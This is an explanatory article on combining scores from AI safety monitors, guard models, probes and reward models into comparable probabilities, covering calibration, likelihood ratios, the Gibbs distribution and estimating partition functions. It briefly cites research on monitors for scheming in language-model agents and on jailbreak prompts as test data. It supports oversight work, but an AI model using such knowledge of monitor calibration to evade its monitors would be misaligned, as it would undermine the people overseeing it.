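# Combining scores from separately trained classifiers, monitors and reward models into comparable probabilities

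## Why scores from different models cannot be compared directly

A score is any number that a learned model gives to an input or an output. Combining scores means using the scores that several separately trained models give to one case to reach a single judgement. In AI safety, the case is often an exchange between a user and a language model, and the scores come largely from monitors, which check another model's inputs, outputs or internal activations for harmful or unwanted behaviour. Developers run more than one monitor because the designs differ in cost and fail on different cases. Each model's training determines the units of its scores, so most of the work in combining them is converting them to a common unit, usually probability.

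### One exchange, three numbers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question, the chatbot replies, and three models score the exchange. The figures in this example are invented.

A probe, a small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations, returns 2.0. This is a logit (log-odds), the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is a probability. A guard model, a language model tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, assigns a probability of 0.97 to the word "unsafe". A reward model, which scores answers and usually learns from human choices between pairs of them, gives the reply a score of −3.1.

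The guard model's 0.97 may be weaker evidence of harm than the probe's 2.0, even though 2.0 converts from log-odds to only 0.88. The guard model might give 0.97 to a fifth of all harmless requests that mention a weapon, while the probe might almost never reach 2.0 on anything harmless. The reward model's −3.1 is even harder to interpret. Low rewards are bad, but if this model gives most replies to medical questions about −4, then −3.1 is a good score for such a reply. To compare the three scores, an operator has to know how each model scores other cases, both harmful and harmless.

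*A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) treats a trained model as a function that assigns an energy to each pairing of an input with a possible answer, where lower energy means a more compatible pair. Rewards and log-probabilities both fit this description once their signs are flipped. Training pushes the energy of right answers below that of wrong ones, but it does not make the gap the same size in different models. Energies are therefore in arbitrary units, and two separately trained models are not guaranteed to share a scale.

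Whether this matters depends on how the model is used. The tutorial lists four uses, and the accompanying slides by LeCun and colleagues add the training requirements for each.

| Use | Question | What training must deliver | Needs probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Which answer fits this input best? | The lowest energy for the correct answer | No |
| Ranking | Which of two answers fits better? | Energies in the right order | No |
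| Detection | Does this answer fit the input? | Energies that rise as the fit gets worse | No, but needs a threshold |
| Conditional density estimation | How probable is each answer, given the input? | Differences between energies of exactly the right size | Yes |

An operator using a single monitor for detection can set a threshold on that monitor's own scale without knowing what a given score means. If every score and the threshold were multiplied by seven, the monitor would flag the same exchanges. LeCun and colleagues advise against using probabilities where the application does not need them, because the normalisation can be intractable. However, their tutorial describes density estimation as necessary when the output goes to a human decision-maker or into another, separately built system. The same need arises when a monitor's score has to be compared with scores from two other monitors.

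Models can be accurate on the simpler uses without having comparable scores. In an example from slides by LeCun and colleagues, two energy surfaces have different shapes but both have their minimum at y = x², so the two models return the same answer for every input.

### What training fixes and what it leaves free

A higher score can reliably mean more harmful even if a given gap between scores, or a score of zero, doesn't always mean the same thing. Scores can also shift with the prompt. Training constrains these properties more in some models than in others.

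Probe scores come closest to having meaningful units. Probes are often trained by logistic regression, which LeCun and colleagues derive as a special case of their framework. Let y be +1 for a harmful training case and −1 for a harmless one, and let s be the probe's score, a logit. The loss on each case is then log(1 + exp(−y·s)), which is large when the score is far on the wrong side of zero. The value of s that minimizes the total loss is the log-odds of harm among training cases that the probe cannot distinguish. Training therefore optimizes the order, spacing and zero point of the scores together, but only for the training set, so a logit of 0 means even odds of harm in that particular mixture of cases.

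The mix of positive and negative examples in training data is often artificial. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) built monitors for scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. All their datasets were half scheming and half benign, though they expected scheming to be rare in practice. The training loss also affects what a score means. A hinge loss, common in support vector machines, stops penalising a case once the right answer scores better than the wrong one by more than a margin the designer sets. A score of 2.0 from a probe trained this way shows which side of the decision boundary a case falls on, but little about how likely the case is to be positive.

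The guard model's 0.97 is already a probability, but it is one the model assigns to a word, and papers calculate it differently. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) takes the model's raw outputs z for the tokens "safe" and "unsafe" and computes exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)). *TWGuard* (2026) instead uses the ordinary softmax probability of the first token if that token is "unsafe", and one minus that probability if it is "safe". If a guard model assigned 0.60 to "unsafe", 0.10 to "safe" and the rest to other tokens, the first method would give 0.86 and the second 0.60.

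Neither reading is necessarily calibrated. A stated probability p is calibrated if the event happens in a fraction p of the cases given that probability. The common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found them mostly overconfident. The lowest average error was 14.4% for classifying prompts and 11.4% for classifying responses. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, a newer guard model, and 8.8% for the guard it introduces.

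Two guard models can also distribute their scores differently. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that writes out its reasoning with one that returns only a label. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, while the label-only guard had a calibration error of 4.3%. A score of 0.97 from the label-only guard can therefore be read as roughly a 97% probability, at least on that benchmark. The same score from the reasoning guard would be unusual and might even indicate doubt. A single guard's confidence can also mean something different on new data. In *UniGuard* (2026), a guard decides a case by itself only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, which was tuned so that the guard would handle 80% of development cases. Without further calibration, the guard handled only 34% to 42% of cases on three unfamiliar benchmarks at the same threshold.

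Training constrains the scores of reward models the least. Each training example contains two answers to the same prompt and a human's choice between them. The Bradley-Terry model, which is usually used to link rewards to choices, depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the stronger point that the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. For example, rewards of −3.1 and −5.1 predict the same preference, about 88% for the better answer, as rewards of 6.9 and 4.9. The minus sign in −3.1 therefore carries no information, and the score could belong to the best possible answer to its prompt. The human choices may also have depended more on helpfulness or style than on harm.

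Some monitors are language models that follow a written instruction and return an integer from 1 to 10. Storf and colleagues used such a suspicion score because it did much better than a yes-or-no verdict at low false-alarm rates, so the order of the integers clearly carries information. The values themselves are harder to interpret. For example, a 5 could be the monitor's actual rating or a default, because the researchers also recorded a 5 whenever the monitor refused or returned no valid score.

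Research on language models that grade the quality of answers, a task close to monitoring, shows how loosely such numbers hold:

- Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, kept the answers, criteria and grading model constant and changed only the range of numbers on offer. After they rescaled everything to 0–100, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0-to-5 scale. Awkward ranges did far worse. With a range of 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% of scores moved that much, against 16.0% with a range of 6 to 7.
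- On a 1-to-10 scale, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that the chosen answers in a set of preference pairs nearly always scored high, often above 8, while the rejected answers scored only slightly lower. A 7 from such a grader may be a poor mark.
- *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared two essay graders that correlated equally well with human marks and found that they differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. An upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale.

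A model can rank items well but score them too high or too low overall. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 configurations of language-model judges with the ratings that workers gave to AI responses in their own occupations. Every configuration ordered pairs of responses better than chance, but the share of responses they rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. Replacing each score x within a task with ax + b, where a is positive, preserves every ranking in that task, but the choice of b can move the task's average to any value. Tests of ranking cannot detect this change, so a monitor that passes them may still use a different scale from other monitors.

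### From a score to the odds of harm

The three numbers in the example become comparable once the operator has the same fact about each: how much more probable that score is for a harmful exchange than for a harmless one. This is the likelihood ratio,

LR = P(score | harm) / P(score | no harm).

The likelihood ratio has no units, so a ratio of 20 means the same thing whether it comes from a probe or a reward model. A ratio of 1 means that the score is no evidence either way. The operator estimates the ratio from labelled cases, or from assumptions used in their place.

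A likelihood ratio measures evidence and is not yet a probability. For that, the operator also needs the base rate, the share of cases in which the event holds before anyone sees a score. Bayes' rule joins the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds, p/(1−p):

odds of harm given the score = LR × odds of harm before the score.

In log-odds the multiplication becomes addition, which is one reason why logits are convenient to work with.

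Suppose one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, so the prior odds of harm are 1 to 999. Suppose also that labelled cases give likelihood ratios of 20 for the probe's score, 50 for the guard model's and 3 for the reward model's. Taken alone, each model then gives the following:

| Model | Score | Likelihood ratio | Odds of harm | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | logit of 2.0 | 20 | 20 to 999 | 2.0% |
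| Guard model | 0.97 on "unsafe" | 50 | 50 to 999 | 4.8% |
| Reward model | −3.1 | 3 | 3 to 999 | 0.3% |

The guard model supplies the strongest evidence here, but its score of 0.97 corresponds to only a 4.8% probability that the exchange is harmful. Combining the three rows into one probability requires a pooling rule and some knowledge of how much the models' errors overlap.

The probability depends heavily on the base rate. Among accounts already under investigation, where perhaps one exchange in ten is harmful, the same likelihood ratio of 50 gives a probability of 85%. This assumes that harmful exchanges get the same scores in both settings, and that harmless ones do too. If investigated users disguise their requests, the ratio will no longer apply.

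An operator cannot read the likelihood ratio directly off the score. If a guard model's score of 0.97 were perfectly calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, the odds that a case with that score was unsafe would be about 32 to 1. Because the prior odds were even, the likelihood ratio would also be 32. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that ratio gives a probability of 3.1%. On the same assumption, the probe's score of 2.0 gives a ratio of 7.4 and a probability of 0.7%. The example uses ratios of 50 and 20 instead because a real model's scores also reflect its errors, which an operator can find only by checking other cases.

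Some published systems assume even odds. The guard by Lek and colleagues scores a text by how much more likely it is under the label "unsafe" than under the label "safe", using log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe), an estimate of the log-likelihood ratio. They then convert this score to a probability with the logistic function, and state that Bayes' rule allows this when safe and unsafe texts are equally common. The two are not equally common in ordinary traffic, so the conversion must also include the base rate.

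Calibration alone does not make a monitor useful. If the base rate is 0.1%, a monitor that gives every exchange a probability of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated, but its likelihood ratio is always 1, so its scores don't help distinguish one exchange from another.

### Two meanings of "turning a score into a probability"

People use "converting scores to probabilities" for two different operations. One is normalising, which rescales the scores a model gives to all possible outputs so that they add up to one. A guard model does this over its labels and a language model over its vocabulary. For energies, the usual formula is the Gibbs distribution, which makes probability proportional to exp(−βE), where E is the energy and β is a positive constant. The other operation is estimating how often harm occurs among cases with a given score. This requires labelled cases or an assumption in their place,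 and it involves no sum over possible outputs.

LeCun and colleagues regard normalising over all outputs as the only consistent way to calibrate energies so that separately trained models can be used together. They add that whether the resulting numbers are good estimates depends on how the model learned its energies from data, not on the conversion. The second point matters more for safety monitoring.

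A normalised score can still be badly calibrated. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether their own answers were correct and recorded the probability of the token "Yes". This score is normalised, because the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its calibration error was 13.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 87.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two small models from 2024. Since 89.4% of the Qwen model's answers were correct, its calibration error could be that large only if it gave "Yes" a low probability for most of its correct answers. A low "Yes" probability from this model was therefore poor evidence of a mistake.

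In the three-model example, 0.97 is a normalised probability over two labels and 4.8% is an estimated frequency of harm. The normalised probability and the frequency of harm differ even more for the reward model. Normalising −3.1 against the rewards of every other possible reply would give this reply's probability under a distribution that favours high rewards. That probability would be tiny for almost any reply, harmful or harmless, because there are so many possible replies. The 0.3% comes from the base rate and from how often harmful and harmless replies receive that score.

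## The Gibbs distribution: from energies to probabilities

The Gibbs distribution converts the energies that a model gives to all possible outputs y for an input x into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(−β·E(y, x)) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of exp(−β·E(y′, x)) over every possible output y′.

The exponential gives each output a positive weight, and the minus sign gives the largest weight to the lowest energy. The inverse temperature β, a positive number, sets how strongly differences in energy affect the probabilities. The normalising constant Z(x), or partition function, is the sum of the weights, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For continuous outputs such as images, an integral replaces the sum.

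Z(x) is the same for every output to a given input, so it cancels from the ratio of two probabilities:

P(y₁ | x) / P(y₂ | x) = exp(−β·[E(y₁, x) − E(y₂, x)]).

An operator can calculate how much more probable one reply is than another from β and the two replies' energies, without computing Z.

### The offset and the scale

Suppose a model assigns energies of 1, 2 and 4 to three possible outputs. At β = 1 their weights are 0.3679, 0.1353 and 0.0183, which sum to Z = 0.5215. Dividing each weight by Z gives the probabilities in the top row of the table. The other rows use different energies, a different β, or both.

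| Energies | β | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 1 | 0.7054 | 0.2595 | 0.0351 |
| 101, 102, 104 | 1 | 0.7054 | 0.2595 | 0.0351 |
| 10, 20, 40 | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 10⁻¹³ |
| 10, 20, 40 | 0.1 | 0.7054 | 0.2595 | 0.0351 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.1 | 0.3780 | 0.3420 | 0.2800 |

Adding the same constant to every energy leaves the probabilities unchanged. As *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, the constant rescales the weights and Z by the same factor, which cancels. The constant can differ between inputs, because each input has its own Z. This matters for reward models, whose training leaves such a constant undetermined for each prompt. LeCun and colleagues conclude that, when a model's training ignores the offset, judging an answer from its energy requires considering the energies of all the other answers.

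Multiplying every energy by ten preserves the ranking but raises the first output's probability from 0.71 to almost 1. The formula depends only on the product of β and E, so setting β to 0.1 restores the original probabilities. The energies alone don't determine the right value of β. Two models could have learned the same thing in units that differ by a factor of ten, and at β = 1 one would look nearly certain and the other only fairly confident.

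Normalising removes the offset but does not set the scale, so LeCun's 2020 lecture notes, *Energy-Based Models*, treat β as a constant to calibrate for each model. A very large β puts almost all the probability on the output with the lowest energy, and a small β spreads it across the outputs. People usually set β by fitting it to labelled cases.

### Why the formula uses an exponential

The exponential is the only continuous rule under which the ratio of two probabilities depends solely on the difference between their energies, so adding the same constant to every energy leaves the probabilities unchanged. Other formulas also turn energies into positive numbers that add up to one. Weights of 1/E, for instance, would give the three outputs probabilities of 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143, but adding 100 to each energy would change all three to about a third.

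LeCun and colleagues note that a Gibbs distribution can approximate any distribution as closely as desired, given a suitable energy function. Setting E = −(1/β)·ln P reproduces a known distribution P, except that probabilities of exactly zero would require infinite energies. The formula alone therefore barely constrains the probabilities, so the information about them has to come from the energies.

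Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, reached the same form by another route, the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that agree with what is known. Suppose an analyst knows only the mean energy U. The probabilities must then satisfy Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ pᵢEᵢ = U. Introducing a multiplier for each constraint, λ and β, gives the quantity

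−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − λ(Σ pᵢ − 1) − β(Σ pᵢEᵢ − U).

At the maximum, its derivative with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

−ln pᵢ − 1 − λ − βEᵢ = 0, so pᵢ = exp(−1 − λ)·exp(−βEᵢ).

The requirement that the probabilities add up to one makes exp(1 + λ) equal to Z, and the result is the Gibbs distribution.

The mean energy determines β. With energies of 1, 2 and 4, a mean of 1.365 gives β = 1, while a mean of 2.333, the plain average, gives β = 0 and equal probabilities. Multiplying the energies and their mean by ten divides β by ten and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Maximum entropy explains the exponential form, but the analyst needs outside data, such as the energies of outputs that actually occurred, to estimate the mean and so set the scale.

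In Jaynes's example, an impurity atom can sit at any of several sites in a crystal, and earlier experiments have shown that the cosine of its position averages 0.3. This weak constraint gives a multiplier of 0.63 and a distribution fairly close to uniform. The estimated chance that the atom reflects a neutron is 0.48, compared with 0.50 if all sites were equally likely. An average of 0.95 would have lowered the estimate to 0.09.

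Jaynes answers the objection that maximum-entropy probabilities need not match observed frequencies by saying that most realistic problems don't require them to. But monitoring does, because a calibrated probability of harm must, by definition, match how often harm occurs. He also acknowledges that for continuous quantities the result depends on the choice of variable, so describing the same outputs on a logarithmic scale could change their probabilities.

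### Logistic, softmax and the guard model's 0.97

With only two outcomes, harm with energy E₁ and no harm with energy E₀, the Gibbs formula reduces to

P(harm) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[E₀ − E₁])).

This is the logistic function, and β·(E₀ − E₁) is the log-odds of harm. A probe's logit is therefore a gap between two energies. Conventions for assigning these energies differ. LeCun and colleagues give the two classes of a simple classifier energies of −G and +G, where G is the classifier's output, so the gap is 2G. An output of 1.0 corresponds to a logit of 2.0 and a probability of 0.88. Mistaking the output itself for the logit would give 0.73.

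For any finite set of outcomes, writing zᵢ for −βEᵢ turns the formula into exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), the softmax function that language models apply to their vocabulary. Liu and colleagues renormalise guard models' outputs over the tokens "safe" and "unsafe", which gives a Gibbs distribution over two outcomes. The energies are the two tokens' raw outputs with their signs flipped, and β is 1. A probability of 0.97 for "unsafe" means that its raw output exceeds that of "safe" by 3.48. Halving β would lower the probability to 0.85, but the verdict would still be "unsafe".

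Leaving out the other tokens changes Z but not the ratio between the two labels' probabilities. So 0.97 is the probability that the guard outputs the word "unsafe", given that it outputs one of the two words.

### The "only consistent way" claim

LeCun and colleagues argue that normalising over all outputs is the only consistent way to calibrate energies, because energies, unlike probabilities, have arbitrary units. The freedom to add a constant to the energies strengthens their case, since a single energy cannot be converted to a probability without some information about the others.

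They state the claim without proving it or defining "consistent". In the 2020 lecture, LeCun said more loosely that separately trained systems need their scores turned into probabilities, and that all other methods are "either inferior or equivalent". He did not refer there to the full set of possible outputs.

Probabilities that are consistent in this sense can still be inaccurate. The table of energies above contains three different normalised distributions, and at most one can match how often the outputs occur. The 2006 tutorial's caveat is that the quality of the probabilities depends on the learned energies and not on the conversion. Strictly, this is true only if β counts as part of the energy, because converting energies of 10, 20 and 40 with a different β gives very different probabilities.

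LeCun also argued in the lecture against normalising models of high-dimensional data or text. He said that all such models are approximations and that normalising makes them "more wrong". If he is right on both points, there is no good way to get comparable probabilities over whole texts from separately trained models of long texts. An operator can avoid the problem by asking a narrower question, such as whether a reply is harmful.

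### How training determines the quality of the probabilities

Training with the negative log-likelihood loss, −ln P(correct answer | x), where P comes from the Gibbs formula, can produce energies with the right gaps. Each training case lowers the energy of the correct answer and raises the energy of every answer in proportion to its current probability. Over many cases with the same input, these two effects balance only when each answer's probability equals the share of cases in which it is correct. The value of β used in training sets the scale of the energy gaps.

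This balance depends on a flexible model, plenty of data and new cases that resemble the old ones. If the new cases differ, a guard model can still rank them well but give inaccurate probabilities. Liu and colleagues tested the guard model WildGuard on jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a chatbot's safety training. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

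A margin loss does not aim for the right gaps at all. The hinge loss stops penalising a case beyond its margin, so training has no reason to make a clear case score better than a marginal one. Take a classifier with score f, a margin of 1, and a group of indistinguishable cases of which a fraction p is harmful. For f between −1 and 1, the average loss is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 + f) = 1 + (1 − 2p)f.

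When p is above one half, this loss falls until f reaches 1, then rises because of the harmless cases. The best score is therefore 1 for any such p. ETH Zurich's *Population minimizers of different loss functions* lists the ideal score under several losses, and the table applies its formulas to three values of p.

| True probability of harm | Hinge loss | Squared error | Negative log-likelihood |
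|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.98 | 4.60 |

An operator can recover p from the last two columns with (1 + f)/2 for squared error and the logistic function for log-likelihood. The hinge column shows only that p is above one half. Applying the logistic function to it would give 0.73 in every row.

Real classifiers have limited data and flexibility, so their scores vary, and a higher score usually means a higher probability. But differences between scores don't reliably match differences in probability. According to scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* documentation, maximum-margin methods typically produce S-shaped calibration curves because they concentrate on hard cases near the decision boundary. This shape means the outputs are too close to the middle of the range.

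Margin losses remain attractive partly because they can produce sparse classifiers, which depend on only some of the training cases, called support vectors. Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, showed that sparseness conflicts with estimating probabilities. A designer who wants to estimate probabilities only when they fall between, for example, 20% and 80% gives up sparseness in that range. With enough data, the share of training cases that become support vectors is at least the share whose true probability falls in that range.

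### Calibrating a yes-or-no event without summing over outputs

In *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, Platt (1999) kept the margin-based training of a support vector machine, then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, to map its scores to probabilities. Fitting the sigmoid requires scores and labels for a set of cases, but no sum over the other outputs that the model could have scored.

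The same approach could give the 0.3% probability of harm for the reward of −3.1 in the three-model example. An operator would label many exchanges with rewards near −3.1 and count the harmful ones. This wouldn't require computing Z over all the other possible replies.

But labels do not remove the offset, which can differ from prompt to prompt. The 0.3% would be correct on average over all prompts, but the raw reward would do little to separate harmful replies from harmless ones. Comparing each reward with those of other replies to the same prompt could make it more informative, but the operator would still need labels to turn the result into a probability of harm.

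Platt's output is normalised, since the probabilities of yes and no add up to one. The 2006 claim therefore holds if "all possible outputs" means the possible values of the quantity being predicted. Harm has only two values, so the sum is trivial. The claim is too strong if it means summing over every reply or image that a model could score.

### When Z does not exist or cannot be computed

Z always exists for a finite set of outputs with finite energies. With infinitely many outputs, the weights have to shrink fast enough for their total to be finite. For example, if the output is a real number y with energy ln(1 + y²), the weights integrate to π at β = 1, but the integral diverges at β = 0.5 or below, so no Gibbs distribution exists for those values.

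LeCun and colleagues give an example in which the weights cannot be normalized for any value of β. The energy is the distance between a function of x and a function of y. If the function of y is bounded, then for a given x the energy is bounded too. The weight therefore never falls below some positive number, and its integral over the whole line is infinite. A common fix adds a term to the energy that acts as a prior on y and makes extreme values improbable.

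The number of possible text strings grows exponentially with length. With two symbols, there are 2ⁿ strings of length n. If each has weight 1/3ⁿ⁺¹, the total over all lengths is 1. If each has weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, every length contributes one half and the total is infinite. A reward model whose rewards always lie between −10 and 10 defines no Gibbs distribution over replies of unlimited length, because every reply's weight stays above a fixed positive minimum and the total is infinite. Defining one requires a maximum length, or weights that include a base model's probabilities, as in the Gibbs form of a tuned policy.

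Even when Z exists, computing it may be impractical. In the experiments in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020), the vocabulary had 50,096 tokens and each generated text was 40 tokens long, so Z was a sum of about 10¹⁸⁸ terms. LeCun and colleagues sort models into five grades by how difficult Z is to compute.

| Grade | How to obtain Z | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Add up a few terms | A guard model's two labels |
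| Analytical | Use a known formula | Energy quadratic in the output, which gives a Gaussian |
| Computable | Factorise a sum with exponentially many terms | Hidden Markov models and other chains or trees |
| Approachable | Use a good approximation | Networks of variables with loops |
| Intractable | Resort to sampling | Long texts scored as a whole |

*Probabilistic Structured Predictors* (2012) proves that computing Z is NP-hard when the outputs are cycles through a fixed set of points, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. With suitably chosen energies, one could use Z to tell whether a network contains a cycle through every point, which is itself an NP-hard problem. The result holds even if drawing cycles uniformly at random is easy.

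*On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions in Energy-Based Sequence Models* (Lin and McCarthy, 2022) constructs a family of sequence models for which no single algorithm can always compute Z. Each model starts with the weights of 1/3ⁿ⁺¹, which add up to 1, and adds k to the weight of a string if it records a complete run of a chosen computer program, from start to halt. Checking any one string is quick. The total is 1 + k if the program halts and 1 if it runs forever, so a method that found Z for every program would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. No randomised method can estimate Z to within a fixed factor, however large, more than two-thirds of the time on every model in the family.

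These proofs assume strings of unlimited length and, for Transformers, arithmetic of unlimited precision. If length is capped, the sum is finite but still has far too many terms to compute. The results also don't affect comparing two strings, since, as Lin and McCarthy note, deciding which has the greater weight does not require Z.

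## Estimating an intractable normalising constant by sampling

Researchers can calculate the exact value of the normalising constant, Z, when there are few possible outputs or the energy has a convenient structure. For whole texts or images, they have to estimate Z from a random sample of outputs. These estimates can be accurate, but they can also be far too low with no sign of the error.

### Exact sums

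Adding up the weights one by one works for a guard model's two labels and for somewhat larger sets. *Comparing Classical Simulation and Sample-Based Learning of Quantum Systems* (2026) trained a neural network that assigns an energy to every string of N bits, and computed Z exactly at every training step to avoid sampling noise. There are about a million strings of 20 bits, but each extra bit doubles the number, so there are about a trillion strings of 40 bits.

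Longer sequences are still manageable if each term of the energy depends only on neighbouring positions. Suppose a model labels each sentence of a three-sentence reply as harmless or harmful. The weight of a complete labelling is the product of its three labels' weights, halved for each pair of neighbouring labels that differ. The forward recursion goes through the reply from left to right and keeps two running totals of weight, one for partial labellings that end in "harmless" and one for those that end in "harmful".

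| Sentence | Weight of "harmless" | Weight of "harmful" | Running total, harmless | Running total, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 9.75 |

For example, the 2.5 in the second row is (2 + ½ × 1) × 1, where the final factor is the label's weight. The two totals in the last row add up to Z = 13.25, which is also the sum over all eight labellings. With L labels and n positions, the recursion takes about n·L² multiplications, while enumeration adds up Lⁿ terms. For 10 labels and 40 positions, that is about 4,000 multiplications instead of 10⁴⁰ terms.

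The recursion can merge all labellings that end in the same label because earlier labels don't affect later weights. A reward model scores the whole reply, and the score can depend on a word in the first sentence together with a word in the last. Two openings that end in the same word then need separate totals, and the number of totals grows as fast as the number of possible texts. Images have the same problem, since even a 28-by-28 grid of black and white pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible states. As *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out, Z also changes whenever training updates the model's parameters, so each exact sum would be valid for only one version of the model.

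A language model on its own avoids the problem because it normalises one token at a time over its vocabulary. An unknown Z appears when another model's score modifies the language model's probabilities. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, write the resulting distribution over replies s to a prompt as

σ(s) = p₀(s)·φ(s) / Z,

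where p₀ is the base model's probability and φ is a non-negative score for the complete reply, called a potential. Setting φ = exp(β·reward) gives the Gibbs form of a tuned policy. If φ is 1 for toxic replies and 0 for all others, Z is the probability that the base model gives a toxic reply to that prompt. In this special case, the normalising constant is itself the probability of an event, although "toxic" means only that a classifier judged the reply to be toxic.

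### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from a proposal distribution q, which must be easy to sample from and have known probabilities. Let f(x) be the weight exp(−βE(x)). With K draws x₁ to x_K, the estimate is

Ẑ = (1/K)·Σ f(x_k)/q(x_k).

Dividing by q corrects for outputs that the proposal favours. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is exactly Z, because the average of f(x)/q(x) under q is Σ q(x)·f(x)/q(x) = Σ f(x) = Z. This requires only that q gives some probability to every output with a positive weight.

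For the energies 1, 2 and 4 from the earlier example, a proposal that gives each output probability 1/3 produces single-draw estimates of 1.104, 0.406 and 0.055. Their average is 0.5215, the true Z. If the proposal were the Gibbs distribution, every draw would give exactly Z, so one draw would be enough. The further the proposal is from the Gibbs distribution, the more the estimates vary.

The relative second moment, the average of (f/q)² divided by Z², measures this variation. It equals 1 for a perfect proposal, and K draws from a worse one are worth roughly K divided by it. Take f(x) = exp(−x²/2), for which Z = √(2π), and a normal proposal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The relative second moment is then

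σ² / √(2σ² − 1).

When σ² is at most 1/2, the integral behind this formula diverges and the variance is infinite. Such a proposal is too narrow and almost never produces values far from zero, where f/q grows without limit. Most estimates therefore leave out part of the sum, and occasionally one is enormous.

A wide proposal is safer, at least in one dimension. With σ = 2 the relative second moment is 1.51, so 1,000 draws are equivalent to about 660 ideal ones. But the second moment grows by a factor of 1.51 with each independent dimension, and in a hundred dimensions it reaches about 9 × 10¹⁷. The logarithm of a typical single-draw estimate would then be about 81 below log Z, and the logarithm of an average over 1,000 draws would usually still be more than 20 below.

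For language models, the obvious proposal is the base model. An operator samples n replies to a prompt and averages their potentials. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the error when the rewards follow a normal distribution. If the rewards have a standard deviation of s and φ = exp(β·reward), the standard deviation of the estimated log Z is about

√(exp(β²s²) − 1) / √n.

The approximation holds only when the result is small. (The paper divides the reward by β, so its β is the reciprocal of the one here.) The table gives the number of replies needed, according to the formula, to reduce the standard deviation to 0.1.

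| β·s | Replies needed per prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 170 |
| 2 | about 5,400 |
| 3 | about 810,000 |
| 4 | about 890 million |

Sampling from the base model is practical when the reward changes its probabilities only slightly. But with a large β, the normalising constant depends mostly on high-reward replies that the base model rarely produces.

Rare events cause the same difficulty. If one reply in 100,000 is toxic, an operator who samples 1,000 replies will find no toxic ones 99% of the time and estimate Z as zero. Zhao and colleagues tested this with TinyStories, a small model that writes children's stories, by looking for stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one could take hundreds of thousands of samples, and importance sampling from the base model generally found none.

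### Annealed importance sampling

The proposal in the hundred-dimensional example failed because it was too different from the target. Neal (1998), in *Annealed Importance Sampling*, replaces this single large jump with many small ones. The method, usually shortened to AIS, works as follows:

1. Choose a starting distribution that is easy to sample from and has a known normalising constant Z₀. Let f₀ be its weights and f the target's weights.
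2. Choose a series of numbers λ that rises from 0 to 1. Each defines an intermediate distribution with weights f₀(x)^(1−λ)·f(x)^λ.
3. Draw x from the starting distribution and set the running weight w to Z₀.
4. Move to the next λ and multiply w by the new weight of x divided by its old weight.
5. Change x with one or more Markov chain moves suited to the new distribution.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until λ reaches 1.
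7. Carry out many independent runs and average their values of w to estimate Z.

A Markov chain move changes x at random in a way that depends only on its current value. The moves in step 5 must leave the intermediate distribution unchanged, meaning that if x follows that distribution before a move, it still does afterwards. A Metropolis move does this by proposing a small change to x and accepting it with probability equal to the new weight divided by the old one, capped at 1. Z cancels from this ratio, so we don't need to know Z to make the moves.

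If x were an exact draw from one intermediate distribution, the ratio in step 4 would on average equal the next distribution's normalising constant divided by the current one's. The product of these ratios of constants is Z/Z₀, so starting with w = Z₀ would give Z on average. In practice, x is rarely an exact draw, but Neal shows that the estimate is still unbiased because a whole run counts as one importance sample from a larger space of possible paths.

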